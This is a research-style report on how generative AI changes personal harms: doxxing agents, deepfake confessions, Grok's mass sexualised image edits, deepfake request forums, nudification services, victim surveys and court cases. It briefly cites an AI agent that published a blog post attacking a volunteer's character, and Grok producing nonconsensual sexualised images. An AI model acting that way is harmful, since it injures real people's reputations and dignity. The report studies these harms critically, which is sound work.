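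Marginal risk depends on what people could already do without the models. An older automated method found only 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts, but a skilled person might have found many of them. Lermen and colleagues say that the models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is that the work takes less effort. The agent took minutes to do work that they think could take a person hours. That makes a large difference to someone who wants to identify hundreds of people, but a smaller one to an obsessive former partner with one target and plenty of free time. The agent may also let people without an investigator's skills succeed, although specialists ran these experiments and no novices took part.

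To dox someone, an abuser has to publish the person's name as well as find it, but publishing takes no more skill than posting a comment. The wrong name can also do harm. The agent gave 251 names for the Hacker News users, and 25 were wrong. If someone had published them all with accusations, about one in ten of the people exposed would have had nothing to do with the account. A less accurate tool is therefore not necessarily safer, because its errors shift some of the harm to bystanders.

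### Fake confessions that viewers know are fake

A fake video may damage its subject even when viewers know it is fake, whereas a cloned voice is of little use to a scammer once the listener recognises it as a clone. Researchers can test for this damage by telling viewers that the video is fake before they watch it.

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit taking a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched a deepfake version after reading a warning that it was fake. Another 100 watched a control version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The average rating was 0.87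 among those who saw the warning and −0.40 in the control group.

The average was also 0.87 among the 52 of the 75 who said they thought the video was fake, so disbelief in the warning does not seem to explain the result. When asked to explain their answers, 28 of these 52 said they judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed. The group that saw the deepfake also considered him less suitable for public office than the control group did, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring a practical consequence.

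In a second experiment with 275 people, the average guilt rating was 2.14 for viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw it with one, and −0.29 for the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. In a third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Without a warning, 88% believed the confession and cited the video as a reason. With a warning, 56% did. This experiment had no control group, so it can't show what viewers would have thought without the confession.

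*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment with 1,250 people in Britain. The participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a local politician driving the car. A warning made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had seen no video. The politician never appeared in the video, so a fake can damage someone's reputation without using their face or voice.

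The main weakness of these experiments is that the people accused in them are invented. If a researcher describes a fictional official and shows a video of him confessing to taking a bribe, a participant may reasonably guess that he took it in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation, but reply that few viewers would call a film character innocent just because the film is fiction. That reply seems to support the objection, because viewers judge a film character by what happens in the film, and these participants may have done the same. A real victim also has colleagues and friends who know other things about them, and the experiments don't show how much a fake would sway those people.

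Many viewers stopped believing that the recording was genuine but still believed the accusation. If the effect carries over to real people, damage to a reputation would not depend on viewers thinking the recording is genuine, though it would still depend on what they believe about the person. This would answer only part of the question of whether harm requires belief. None of these experiments tested sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate their subject even if nobody believes them. The experiments do suggest that a platform that labels a fake confession but leaves it online does not prevent all of the damage, because some of it is done once people have watched.

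### Why experiments stop before the injury

Researchers may not harass people, expose them or circulate sexual fakes of them to see what happens. Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify any truly anonymous account on Hacker News or Reddit. Clark and Lewandowsky accused only fictional people.

Even mild deception requires a lot of oversight. The staff in the university experiment could not opt out, because the training was compulsory. Data protection officers, the university's administration and security officer, and an elected staff council all took part in approving the experiment. The researchers read every personalised email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate. They recorded clicks anonymously so nobody could get into trouble at work, which also meant nobody could withdraw their data afterwards. Such a group would probably not approve an experiment with threats or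 fake nudes, because the distress would be what the researchers wanted to measure.

Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem more easily, because working with a virus that cannot replicate by itself still tests many of the skills that a dangerous one would require. Researchers cannot humiliate a student in front of classmates without harming the student. The experimental evidence is therefore strongest for fraud, even though fraud fits the argument's first premise badly. It is weakest for threats and sexual deepfakes, which fit the premise best, so evidence about those injuries has to come mostly from the people who suffered them.

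To test the whole argument directly, researchers would give the same novices a harmless version of each kind of task and count how many finish. The novices might clone the voice of a consenting partner and also try to assemble a harmless piece of DNA. The trials in Cambridge and Los Alamos gave novices only the laboratory tasks. In the experiments on cloned voices, phishing and fake confessions, the researchers made the outputs themselves, so the results show how recipients react but not how many people could have made those outputs.

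## Observations of tools in use

Records from real services show what people do with AI tools when nobody has set them a task. Most count images, posts or requests rather than people, and they leave out anyone who tried and gave up. They are therefore better evidence of how much abuse a tool makes possible than of how many people could commit it.

### Image editing by Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. From 29 December 2025, X users could ask Grok's public account to edit other people's pictures. They typed an instruction, such as to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

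*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures containing women among 525,000 of the January images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

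The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, made a separate estimate that also included men and children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. It found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these results.

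With a sample this large, chance could move the 65% by less than one percentage point. Chance matters more for the images of children, whose true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The biggest uncertainty is what the three million images were. They can't be taken as a count of sexual deepfakes, because CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. CCDH also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the subjects had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

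AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Together these figures suggest that about 43% of the images showed scantily dressed women, close to the newspaper's 41%, although this sample came mostly from the last week of December. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin sampled about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of them requested nonconsensual images of real women or minors. That share may not hold for the millions of images, but it makes it hard to believe that most of them were harmless jokes.

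Grok users also didn't need a separate step to distribute the picture, because the same request made and published it. Some users made their requests in replies to photos women had posted of themselves, where the women and their followers were likely to see the result. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised image of herself. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told the newspaper that earlier "nudifying" tools had never had such distribution or been so easy to use.

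Conger and colleagues compare the total with one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a video takes more work than a picture and many of Grok's images showed swimwear rather than nudity. Still, Grok's account posted more than ten times as many images on an average day as the site had videos at its peak.

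None of these counts shows how many people sent requests. The rise was also partly due to attention. The editing feature had been available for two days before Musk's post, and many people who could already have used it seem to have started only after seeing others use it.

### What the restrictions changed

On 8 or 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that the account then stopped meeting most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many existing images stayed up. On 15 January anyone could still see 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample.

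These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation had already found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with the app, according to Indicator, which reports on online deception. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October the company, now SpaceXAI, had also introduced measures to stop users in Britain from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content on the separate service.

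The restrictions show that a company can cut public abuse sharply within days if it controls both the tool that makes the images and the platform where they are posted, but abuse as a whole may not have fallen as much. Someone who moved to the app lost the automatic audience but could still send the picture to a group chat, and nobody outside the company can count pictures made in private. Even on X, outside researchers depend on the company's cooperation. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes well beyond Grok, and that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it.

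Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed risks, took reports from users and moderated content, and would now decide whether X had broken the law.

### A board where people ask for images

People on some forums ask another person to make a picture, whereas Grok's users could ask the tool itself. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the adult request board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. A requester typically posts an ordinary photograph of someone and describes the sexual image they want. A "provider", who has the software and knows how to use it, may then make the image and post it in the same thread.

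Using automated classifiers, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.78% of the deepfakes, though the same person may appear in more than one. The classifier that separated celebrities from others correctly labelled 88 of 100 test images. It counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, so the rest were mostly people with little or no public profile.

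The study contrasts this with 4.7% in earlier research and concludes that abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. Part of the difference, however, comes from the choice of site, because the earlier research covered one that allowed only celebrity targets and the request board has no such rule. The share also varies within 4chan. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied a different board and classified 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities but only 190 as requests for private individuals. They analysed only text, so they would have missed many requests that consisted of a photograph and a few words.

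*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* also supports the finding for the request board itself. Researchers read 1,000 opening posts made there between November 2024 and September 2025 and judged 86.1% to be requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

On the board, people without any skill can cause harm by using someone else's, but they then depend on that person. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and found a matching image for only 22.60% of them. The true rate is probably higher, because they matched faces automatically and would have missed unclear ones. Most requesters still seem to have got nothing, so providers willing to spend time on requests were scarce.

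Among providers who posted under a name, 61 made at least five items each, and together they made 20.66% of the total. The most prolific made 780. About 91% of all posts were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether a similarly small group made the rest. If so, a few hundred skilled people could be behind almost everything on the board, and stopping them would leave thousands of requesters unable to get images there.

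Providers also influence requests. Requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads, which suggests that some people ask only when they see an offer. Some providers accept only private individuals as targets. Others say they are more likely to choose a request that includes the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, details that tie the image to a real identity.

Many requesters could presumably have paid a website instead of asking on the board, since Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as $0.06 per image. But the board is free, and video is harder to make at home because one widely used video model needs a more powerful graphics card than many users own. A large number of requests therefore does not prove that all the requesters lacked another way to make a picture.

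### Learning and buying the ability

People who cannot find a provider may learn to make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from a 4chan board and 78,308 from six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. On the 4chan board, only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) got a reply that met the study's definition of fulfilment. This rate can't be compared directly with the 22.60% found by Cui and colleagues, who searched the whole thread for the same face, while Medeiros and colleagues looked for replies to the request itself.

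Three-quarters of requests for tools and other resources on this board were for ways to generate images independently. Regular users, whom the researchers call "educators", answered questions and shared guides. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had first appeared in some other role, such as joining discussions. Of those 71, 40 had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. That fits the idea that teaching creates new makers, but the study doesn't report how many users who never made an image had also talked to educators, so the teaching may have made less difference than the figure suggests. These user counts also cover only named users, who wrote less than 5% of the posts.

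Written instructions may also help people more here than in laboratory work. Cui and colleagues found links to two guides that led readers from installing the software to a finished result and required no background in machine learning. Forum records can't show how many readers got stuck, though, because people who give up rarely post about it.

On Reddit, the same study found mostly advertising for commercial services. Of 17,386 users, 1,543 mentioned at least one "nudification" app, and two-thirds of those users also posted a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits when someone else signs up or pays. One post attracted 380 further replies with such links, some of them probably from automated accounts. Customers don't need skill or a stranger willing to help, but they do need the service to stay online and a way to pay for it.

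### Who keeps the tools available

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, from training data to payment. Several of them belong to large companies that could refuse to deal with the services:

| What a service needs | Evidence that it depends on others |
|---|---|
| Hosting | Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudification websites |
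| Accounts | Google's sign-in system worked on 53 of the same 85 |
| App stores | A 2026 investigation found 55 apps that could undress people in Google's store and 47 in Apple's |
| Customers | Services advertised on large social networks and appeared in ordinary search results |
| Payment | Sellers displayed the logos of well-known payment companies |

Web hosting is a non-physical bottleneck, but it limits suppliers much more than users. Each chemical attacker has to acquire a chemist's skill, whereas one hosting company serves all of a website's customers at once. Users don't notice the constraint until the website loses its host, and then they are all cut off together. The number of people able to make a sexual deepfake could therefore drop suddenly, at least until they find a replacement.

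Nudification tools may have many users. Ding and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 nudification services that together received more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. They also report that the apps in the 2026 investigation had more than 705 million downloads. Neither figure is a count of perpetrators, because visitors don't necessarily make anything and some of the apps may have had other uses.

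### What happened after closures and bans

If particular sites and tools were bottlenecks for abuse, closing or removing them should reduce it. The best test so far came in early May 2025, when one of the largest sexual deepfake sites closed after a critical service provider withdrew its service. The withdrawal came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* compares activity on three other sites before and after the closure.

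The researchers estimated what would have happened without these events. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events. They treated any later gap between the two as the events' effect. To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the events had affected it.

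On one forum, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. None of the comparison sections differed as much from what was expected. The request board on 4chan received about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change. There was no sign of an overall fall in posting.

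Users moving from the closed site could account for the 737 extra posts a week on a single forum only if they became far more active, because the closed site had only 48,734 posts in total, or about 130 a week over its seven years. The increase on that forum also began in March, before either the closure or the bill. An improved image generator released that spring could have produced a similar pattern, since it would have increased posts in deepfake sections without affecting other pornography. The study can't separate the effects of the closure from those of the bill, and it is stronger evidence that the two together failed to suppress the abuse than that they made it worse.

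Removing tools has had similarly limited results. In spring 2025, a popular host of user-made image models banned those depicting real people. Ding and colleagues cite a report that users then copied more than 5,000 of the models to another host. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in discussion of such tools on 4chan in July and August, but the two-month delay makes a connection to the ban uncertain. Cui and colleagues examined 1,451 sexual models that board users had shared, nearly all through one archive. Of the models on that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once but remained available.

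There is less evidence about payment. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* cites earlier work on other problematic content, which found that sites that lost mainstream payment services turned to alternatives such as cryptocurrency. Cutting off referral rewards may do more to reduce advertising. In October 2025 one nudification company changed its terms so that it could cancel these rewards and remove credits. Mentions of its app on Reddit then fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints. The figures don't show whether people used the app less, and some moved to its competitors.

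National bans are harder to assess. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok in January, but no one seems to have published measurements of whether people there stopped making images or switched to another tool. The nearest comparison is with a different problem, online sex trafficking. After the US passed laws against it in 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed, and within months advertisements and visits to sites outside US jurisdiction had increased.

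So far, closures seem to inconvenience committed users without stopping them, but that may not be true of casual users. The people in these forum studies had already found a deepfake forum, and many knew where else to look. A teenager who would have tried an app after seeing it advertised might do nothing without the advertisement, and would not appear in these records.

### Misuse that is harder to count

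Researchers can count sexual deepfakes on a public board because the images are visible and software can often recognise them as synthetic. Fraud, harassment and doxxing are much harder to attribute to AI. Someone who reports a scam call may not know whether the voice was a clone, and listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues usually mistook a clone for the real speaker. A fraud total based on victims' reports therefore includes both losses that depended on AI and losses that would have occurred without it. Researchers also cannot tell from a threatening message whether AI drafted it, or from a published home address whether an AI agent or a former partner found it.

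AI developers can see requests on their own services, but they often can't tell whether a user sent the resulting message or whether it hurt anyone. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports made to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2025 about users trying to generate child sexual abuse material. These are reports of attempts, and one user could account for several.

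Developers also cannot see what people do with models after downloading them. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify the source of the items on the request board. It attributed about 58% of the fully synthetic images and about 74% of the videos to four openly available model families. Misuse reports from companies that run closed services would leave out all of these images and videos.

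### Does reach limit the harm?

Some people argue that the hard part of causing harm with content is getting anyone to look at it. A tool that makes a thousand fake pictures does not bring its user an audience for them. If reaching an audience is the main limit, making content easier to produce adds little harm, and the number of actors able to cause harm depends on how many can attract attention.

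This argument is persuasive for political propaganda and for fakes of celebrities, whose makers compete for a mass audience. The request board also gives it some support. Cui and colleagues found one celebrity's fake images in 38 different threads, while images of women who were not celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Many of these women may never learn that the images exist. Strangers have seen the images, but the women may not have suffered the humiliation of being seen by people they know.

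Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or colleague already shares an audience with them, and a group chat of thirty people is enough. A person who gets an image of a classmate from a stranger on a forum can copy it into that chat, where researchers studying the forum wouldn't see it. The forum's small audience therefore doesn't tell us how many people eventually see the image.

Known incidents show that people use nudification services to harm others, but not how often. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. That is far fewer than the millions of people who visited nudification services in a single month. Either most visitors make no images or keep them private, or most victims never appear in a public report.

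Limits on distribution can still prevent some harm, especially on large networks. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes on their platforms. Such measures can keep a picture first shared in a school chat from circulating for years. They are much less likely to stop the first thirty people from seeing it, particularly if the chat is private and the picture is new.

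## Surveys of victims and perpetrators

Surveys measure numbers of people, whereas forum records mostly show numbers of images and requests. Surveys can also reach someone whose picture was shared only in one private chat, or someone who made a picture and told nobody. But their results depend on what respondents know about and are willing to admit.

Nicola Henry of RMIT University and Rebecca Umbach of Google surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States for the largest recent study focused on AI-made sexual images. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% of respondents had, since turning 18, had someone use AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, share such an image, or threaten to share one. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports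 that 3.2% admitted doing at least one of these things to somebody else.

### Who answered, and what the survey asked

Sago, a market research company, recruited about 2,400 people in each country from its online panels. The researchers chose the three countries because they had evidence of heavy traffic to deepfake pornography there, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The project's web page, RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, dates the work to 2024 and names Google as the funder. Google has a stake in the subject because its app store has carried apps that undress people in photographs.

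One question asked how many times respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. Showing a friend a picture on a phone therefore counted as sharing, and the picture did not have to be convincing. The survey counted images made with AI separately. Hedrih reports that 1.4% of respondents admitted doing this with altered images that did not involve AI, and that 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved.

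In a sample of this size, chance could move the 3.2% by about 0.4 percentage points and the 7% by about 0.6. Inaccurate answers could matter more. Some people click through paid surveys without reading them, and a few careless answers can distort the estimate of anything rare. If 1% of this panel had ticked "yes" without meaning it, they would make up nearly a third of the roughly 231 people counted as perpetrators. Perpetrators who denied what they had done would lower the figure, and nobody knows which error is larger.

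### Harm reported by victims

About 87% of the victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. HealthDay (2026) gives their reactions by sex:

| Reaction | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative reaction | 88% | 71% |
| Depressed | 43% | 26% |
| Afraid for their safety | 42% | 18% |
| Sad | 33% | 11% |
| Found it funny | 4% | 12% |
| "OK with it" | 1% | 11% |

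None of the three kinds of abuse in the survey involves a physical attack or skilled physical work, and victims can suffer depression and fear before anyone else acts. The survey therefore supports the claim that harm can follow directly from receiving an output or learning about it. It supports this less clearly for lost work and damaged relationships, which usually depend on how employers, partners or friends respond. The published results do not show how many victims suffered only direct harm, or whether anyone later attacked them.

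Harm was common but not universal. One middle-aged American man said that someone had made fake pictures of him and tried to blackmail him, "and I just laughed". Nearly three in ten men and about one in eight women did not report a negative reaction. Some of them must still have reported an effect on their lives, because 87% of victims did so, while only about 76% (averaging the two sexes) reported a negative reaction. Either the effects came later, or the survey counted effects that the victims did not much mind.

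Every victim in the survey knew about the abuse, so it can't settle whether an image that its subject never discovers does any harm.

### Whether the image had to be believed

A woman who sees a sexual deepfake of herself knows she did not do what it shows, so her distress can't come from being deceived, although it may come from fear that others will be. One young American woman told the researchers that a friend had assumed a deepfake video of her was real and forwarded it to her, then found out it wasn't her. Other victims described what the images showed but didn't say whether anyone was fooled.

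The survey counted fake images whether or not they looked real, but no published result compares the harm from convincing and crude images. The survey therefore shows that people report harm from images they know are fake, but not how much of that harm would remain if every viewer also knew the images were fake.

According to Hedrih, 0.3% of respondents, or about 20 people, admitted threatening to share altered sexual images that did not exist. Such a threat works only if the victim believes the images exist, but the perpetrator doesn't need any tool.

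### Why more men reported abuse

Men reported abuse more often than women (10.2% compared with 3.8%). This is surprising, since most of the people in minimal clothing in the images from Grok were women. The difference is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey by Flynn and colleagues in which men also reported higher rates of both victimisation and perpetration. Perpetrators also reported sharing images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%).

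Blackmail may explain part of the gap. New Atlas' *‘Sextortion’ among adults more common than you think* reports on an earlier survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, in which 15.7% of men and 13.4% of women had received a threat to share intimate images of them, whether real or fake. That gap is much smaller, so blackmail alone probably can't explain a rate more than twice as high among men. Women may also be less likely to learn about images of themselves, if strangers trade those images on forums they never visit. If so, the survey that found the larger gap misses more female victims than male ones.

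Women were less likely than men to report abuse but much more likely to be frightened by it, and these differences partly cancel out. If the reactions in the table apply to everyone who reported abuse, about 18 in every 1,000 men surveyed had feared for their safety because of it, compared with about 16 in every 1,000 women.

### Who the perpetrators are and what motives they give

The most common reasons people gave for making images were to experiment with the technology and to show off. The most common reasons they gave for sharing them were to have fun and to make a joke. Only 22% of those who made images and 26% of those who shared them said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Money was a motive for 12% of those who made images and 20% of those who shared them. Respondents may have chosen the reasons that made them look least bad, but it isn't obvious that many were hiding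 a wish to do serious damage. A joke can hurt its target as much as an act of revenge, so counting only people who intend harm would leave out many who cause it.

For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, researchers at Monash University in Australia interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators of sexual deepfake abuse in June 2024. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* reports four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm, and approval from peers. One man said his friends had been in awe and had asked him how he did it. The perpetrators often played down or denied the harm they had caused. Participants were recruited because of their experience with sexual deepfakes, so the interviews can't show how common any motive is.

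All ten perpetrators had made and shared images. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based on the same interviews, found that they most commonly sent the images by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends or family, or to their own friends, which required only an ordinary messaging app.

Victims and perpetrators gave different accounts of how they knew each other. Perpetrators in the three-country survey most often targeted current or former sexual partners. Among victims, 56% said they knew the person responsible only online, 30% had met or interacted with the person face to face, and 14% knew nothing about the person. The difference may arise because some of the partners had met the perpetrator only online, or because professional blackmailers, who can each threaten hundreds of people from another country, account for many of the victims but hardly ever join a survey panel. The number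 of perpetrators therefore can't be calculated from the number of victims.

School cases are therefore also a poor model for much of the abuse that adults report. Someone known only online doesn't share a classroom or an office with the victim, but can still threaten the victim directly and can often find the victim's friends through social media.

### Earlier surveys and surveys of teenagers

Surveys have counted different things, so their results are hard to compare. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found few estimates for deepfakes and noted that studies often combine them with other abuse, such as the sharing of real intimate pictures. For example, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) covers all intimate images made, taken or shared without consent.

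*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) used the same ten-country survey to study fakes separately. The survey asked about "deepfake pornography" and focused on videos and pictures in which one person's face replaces another's. The 2019 survey by Flynn and colleagues was much broader because it included any digitally altered sexual image, however it was made.

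| Survey | People surveyed | What counted | Victims | Admitted perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | 6,109 aged 16 to 64 | Deepfakes and other digitally altered images | 14.1% | Not given here |
| Ten countries, published 2024 | Over 16,000 adults | "Deepfake pornography", mainly face swaps | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Australia, UK and US, 2024 | 7,231 adults | Intimate images made or altered with AI | 7% | 3.2% |

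The surveys asked about different acts in different countries, so differences between the rows don't show whether this abuse became more or less common as the tools became easier to use. The figure in the last row is half that in the first row and three times that in the second-to-last row.

*AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a national study of Australian adolescents. The study surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in early 2026, according to *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026) by Kate Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had.

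That is not the share of teenagers who were victims, because victims' close friends could also answer "yes". If three friends of each victim did so (an invented figure), only about one respondent in 100 would be a victim. The category is also broader than the one in the adult surveys, because it covers online sexual victimisation involving AI, not only fake images. The title of Chaney's page states that AI was involved in one in four cases of image-based abuse, which would mean that three in four happened without it.

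### Did easier tools create more perpetrators?

A survey carried out only once can't show that sexual deepfakes of ordinary people are becoming more common, though HealthDay may be right that they are. Henry herself says that nobody yet knows how quickly easier access is increasing the number of victims, according to UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images*.

To measure a change, researchers would need to have asked similar people the same questions before generative AI became widely available. The 2019 survey is the closest to such a baseline, and its figure of 14.1% shows that altered sexual images were already a common complaint. Some of the people in the 3.2% might otherwise have used ordinary editing software, so they may not all count towards AI's marginal risk. The 1.4% who admitted using altered images without AI show that the older methods are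 still in use.

The questions also covered respondents' whole adult lives, so the answers don't separate acts in the past month from acts years earlier. Asking about the past 12 months and repeating the survey each year would make a trend much easier to see. Researchers could also ask perpetrators whether they had altered images before using AI. Even then, the survey would miss victims who never learn that an image exists and perpetrators who won't admit making one.

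The 2024 survey may also understate the current rate, because it predates both X letting users edit strangers' photographs through Grok and the cheaper, better tools of 2025 and 2026. Repeating the survey now might produce a higher rate, but without a comparable earlier baseline, it still would not show how much of the 2024 figure was due to AI.

### Most people who could do it have not

In these three countries, 3.2% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Far more could probably obtain one, since it takes little more than a phone, a photograph and a small payment. If 80% could, the people who admitted doing any of these things would be about 4% of those able to. Even if the true number of perpetrators were five times as high, four in five of the people able to do these things would not have done any of them.

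Some of them have no wish to make such an image, and others may not know that they could, so not all of them are holding back. Henry, Beard and Given (2026) found in *‘It’s still abuse’* that respondents in the same three countries strongly condemned the abuse but were not very familiar with it.

People who look for sexual deepfakes are a more informative group because they know that the images exist. In the three-country survey, 18% of respondents had deliberately viewed them, most often out of curiosity. Even if every admitted perpetrator was also a viewer, more than four in five viewers did not report making, sharing or threatening to share one. So knowledge and curiosity are not enough to turn most people into perpetrators.

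The motives people gave fit the idea that easier tools attract more perpetrators, because someone who only wants to try out the technology or amuse friends is unlikely to do much work for it. But the survey had no question about whether anyone would have acted without AI.

People who have already decided to abuse someone may also hold back from doing more. One man interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had posted fake sexual images of his former partner on WhatsApp. He said he had been tempted to post them on pornography websites as well, to damage her career, but he didn't.

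## Case reports of harm with and without further steps

Court records and news reports cover fewer incidents than surveys but in more detail, so we can trace who made an output, how it reached people, and what others had to do before anyone was harmed. In the six main cases below, the first harm often came quickly, but the largest harm sometimes depended on what other people did.

| Case | First harm | What further harm required |
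|---|---|---|
| Faked recording of a school principal, Maryland, 2024 | Thousands of people heard what seemed to be his racist remarks | His employer removed him and strangers threatened him |
| Fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, Spain, 2023 | Other pupils saw them | A girl had to pay, in one reported extortion attempt |
| Chatbots posing as a real woman, Massachusetts, until 2024 | Strangers learned how to find her | Strangers had to contact or visit her |
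| Deepfake video call at Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | None until an employee paid | The thieves had to move the money |
| Stalking of 11 women, United States, 2025 | Threats and exposure online | The stalker travelled to them |
| Blog post by an AI agent about a software volunteer, 2026 | Readers saw an attack on his character | An employer, for example, would have to believe it |

### A faked recording in Maryland

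In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports the facts a prosecutor later read out in court. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert. A forensic expert found that someone had then added background noise to make the clip more realistic.

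Cloning Eiswert's voice took little technical skill. Darien's main advantage was that he worked at the school, so he had a recording of Eiswert and knew which colleagues' names to use. A stranger could have cloned the voice from a public speech, but would probably have written a less believable script.

He also needed only a small audience at first. Someone using an email account that police tied to Darien sent the clip to two teachers, and it was on social media about 30 minutes later. The Baltimore Banner, citing the charging documents, reports that one teacher forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message". The clip soon appeared on an Instagram account with 261,000 followers.

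Eiswert's reputation collapsed within a day. The school system removed him at once, strangers threatened him and his family, and he needed police at his home. Teachers who thought the clip was genuine feared that somebody had hidden recording devices around the school. The removal and the threats were further harms that depended on how other people responded.

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the recording was fake. Police did not arrest Darien until April, and investigators took nine months to get into his phone. When the case ended in April 2025, the judge said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the recording, but that a "good section of the community" would always see him differently. This was only a prediction, but it matches what Clark and Lewandowsky found with their fictional official.

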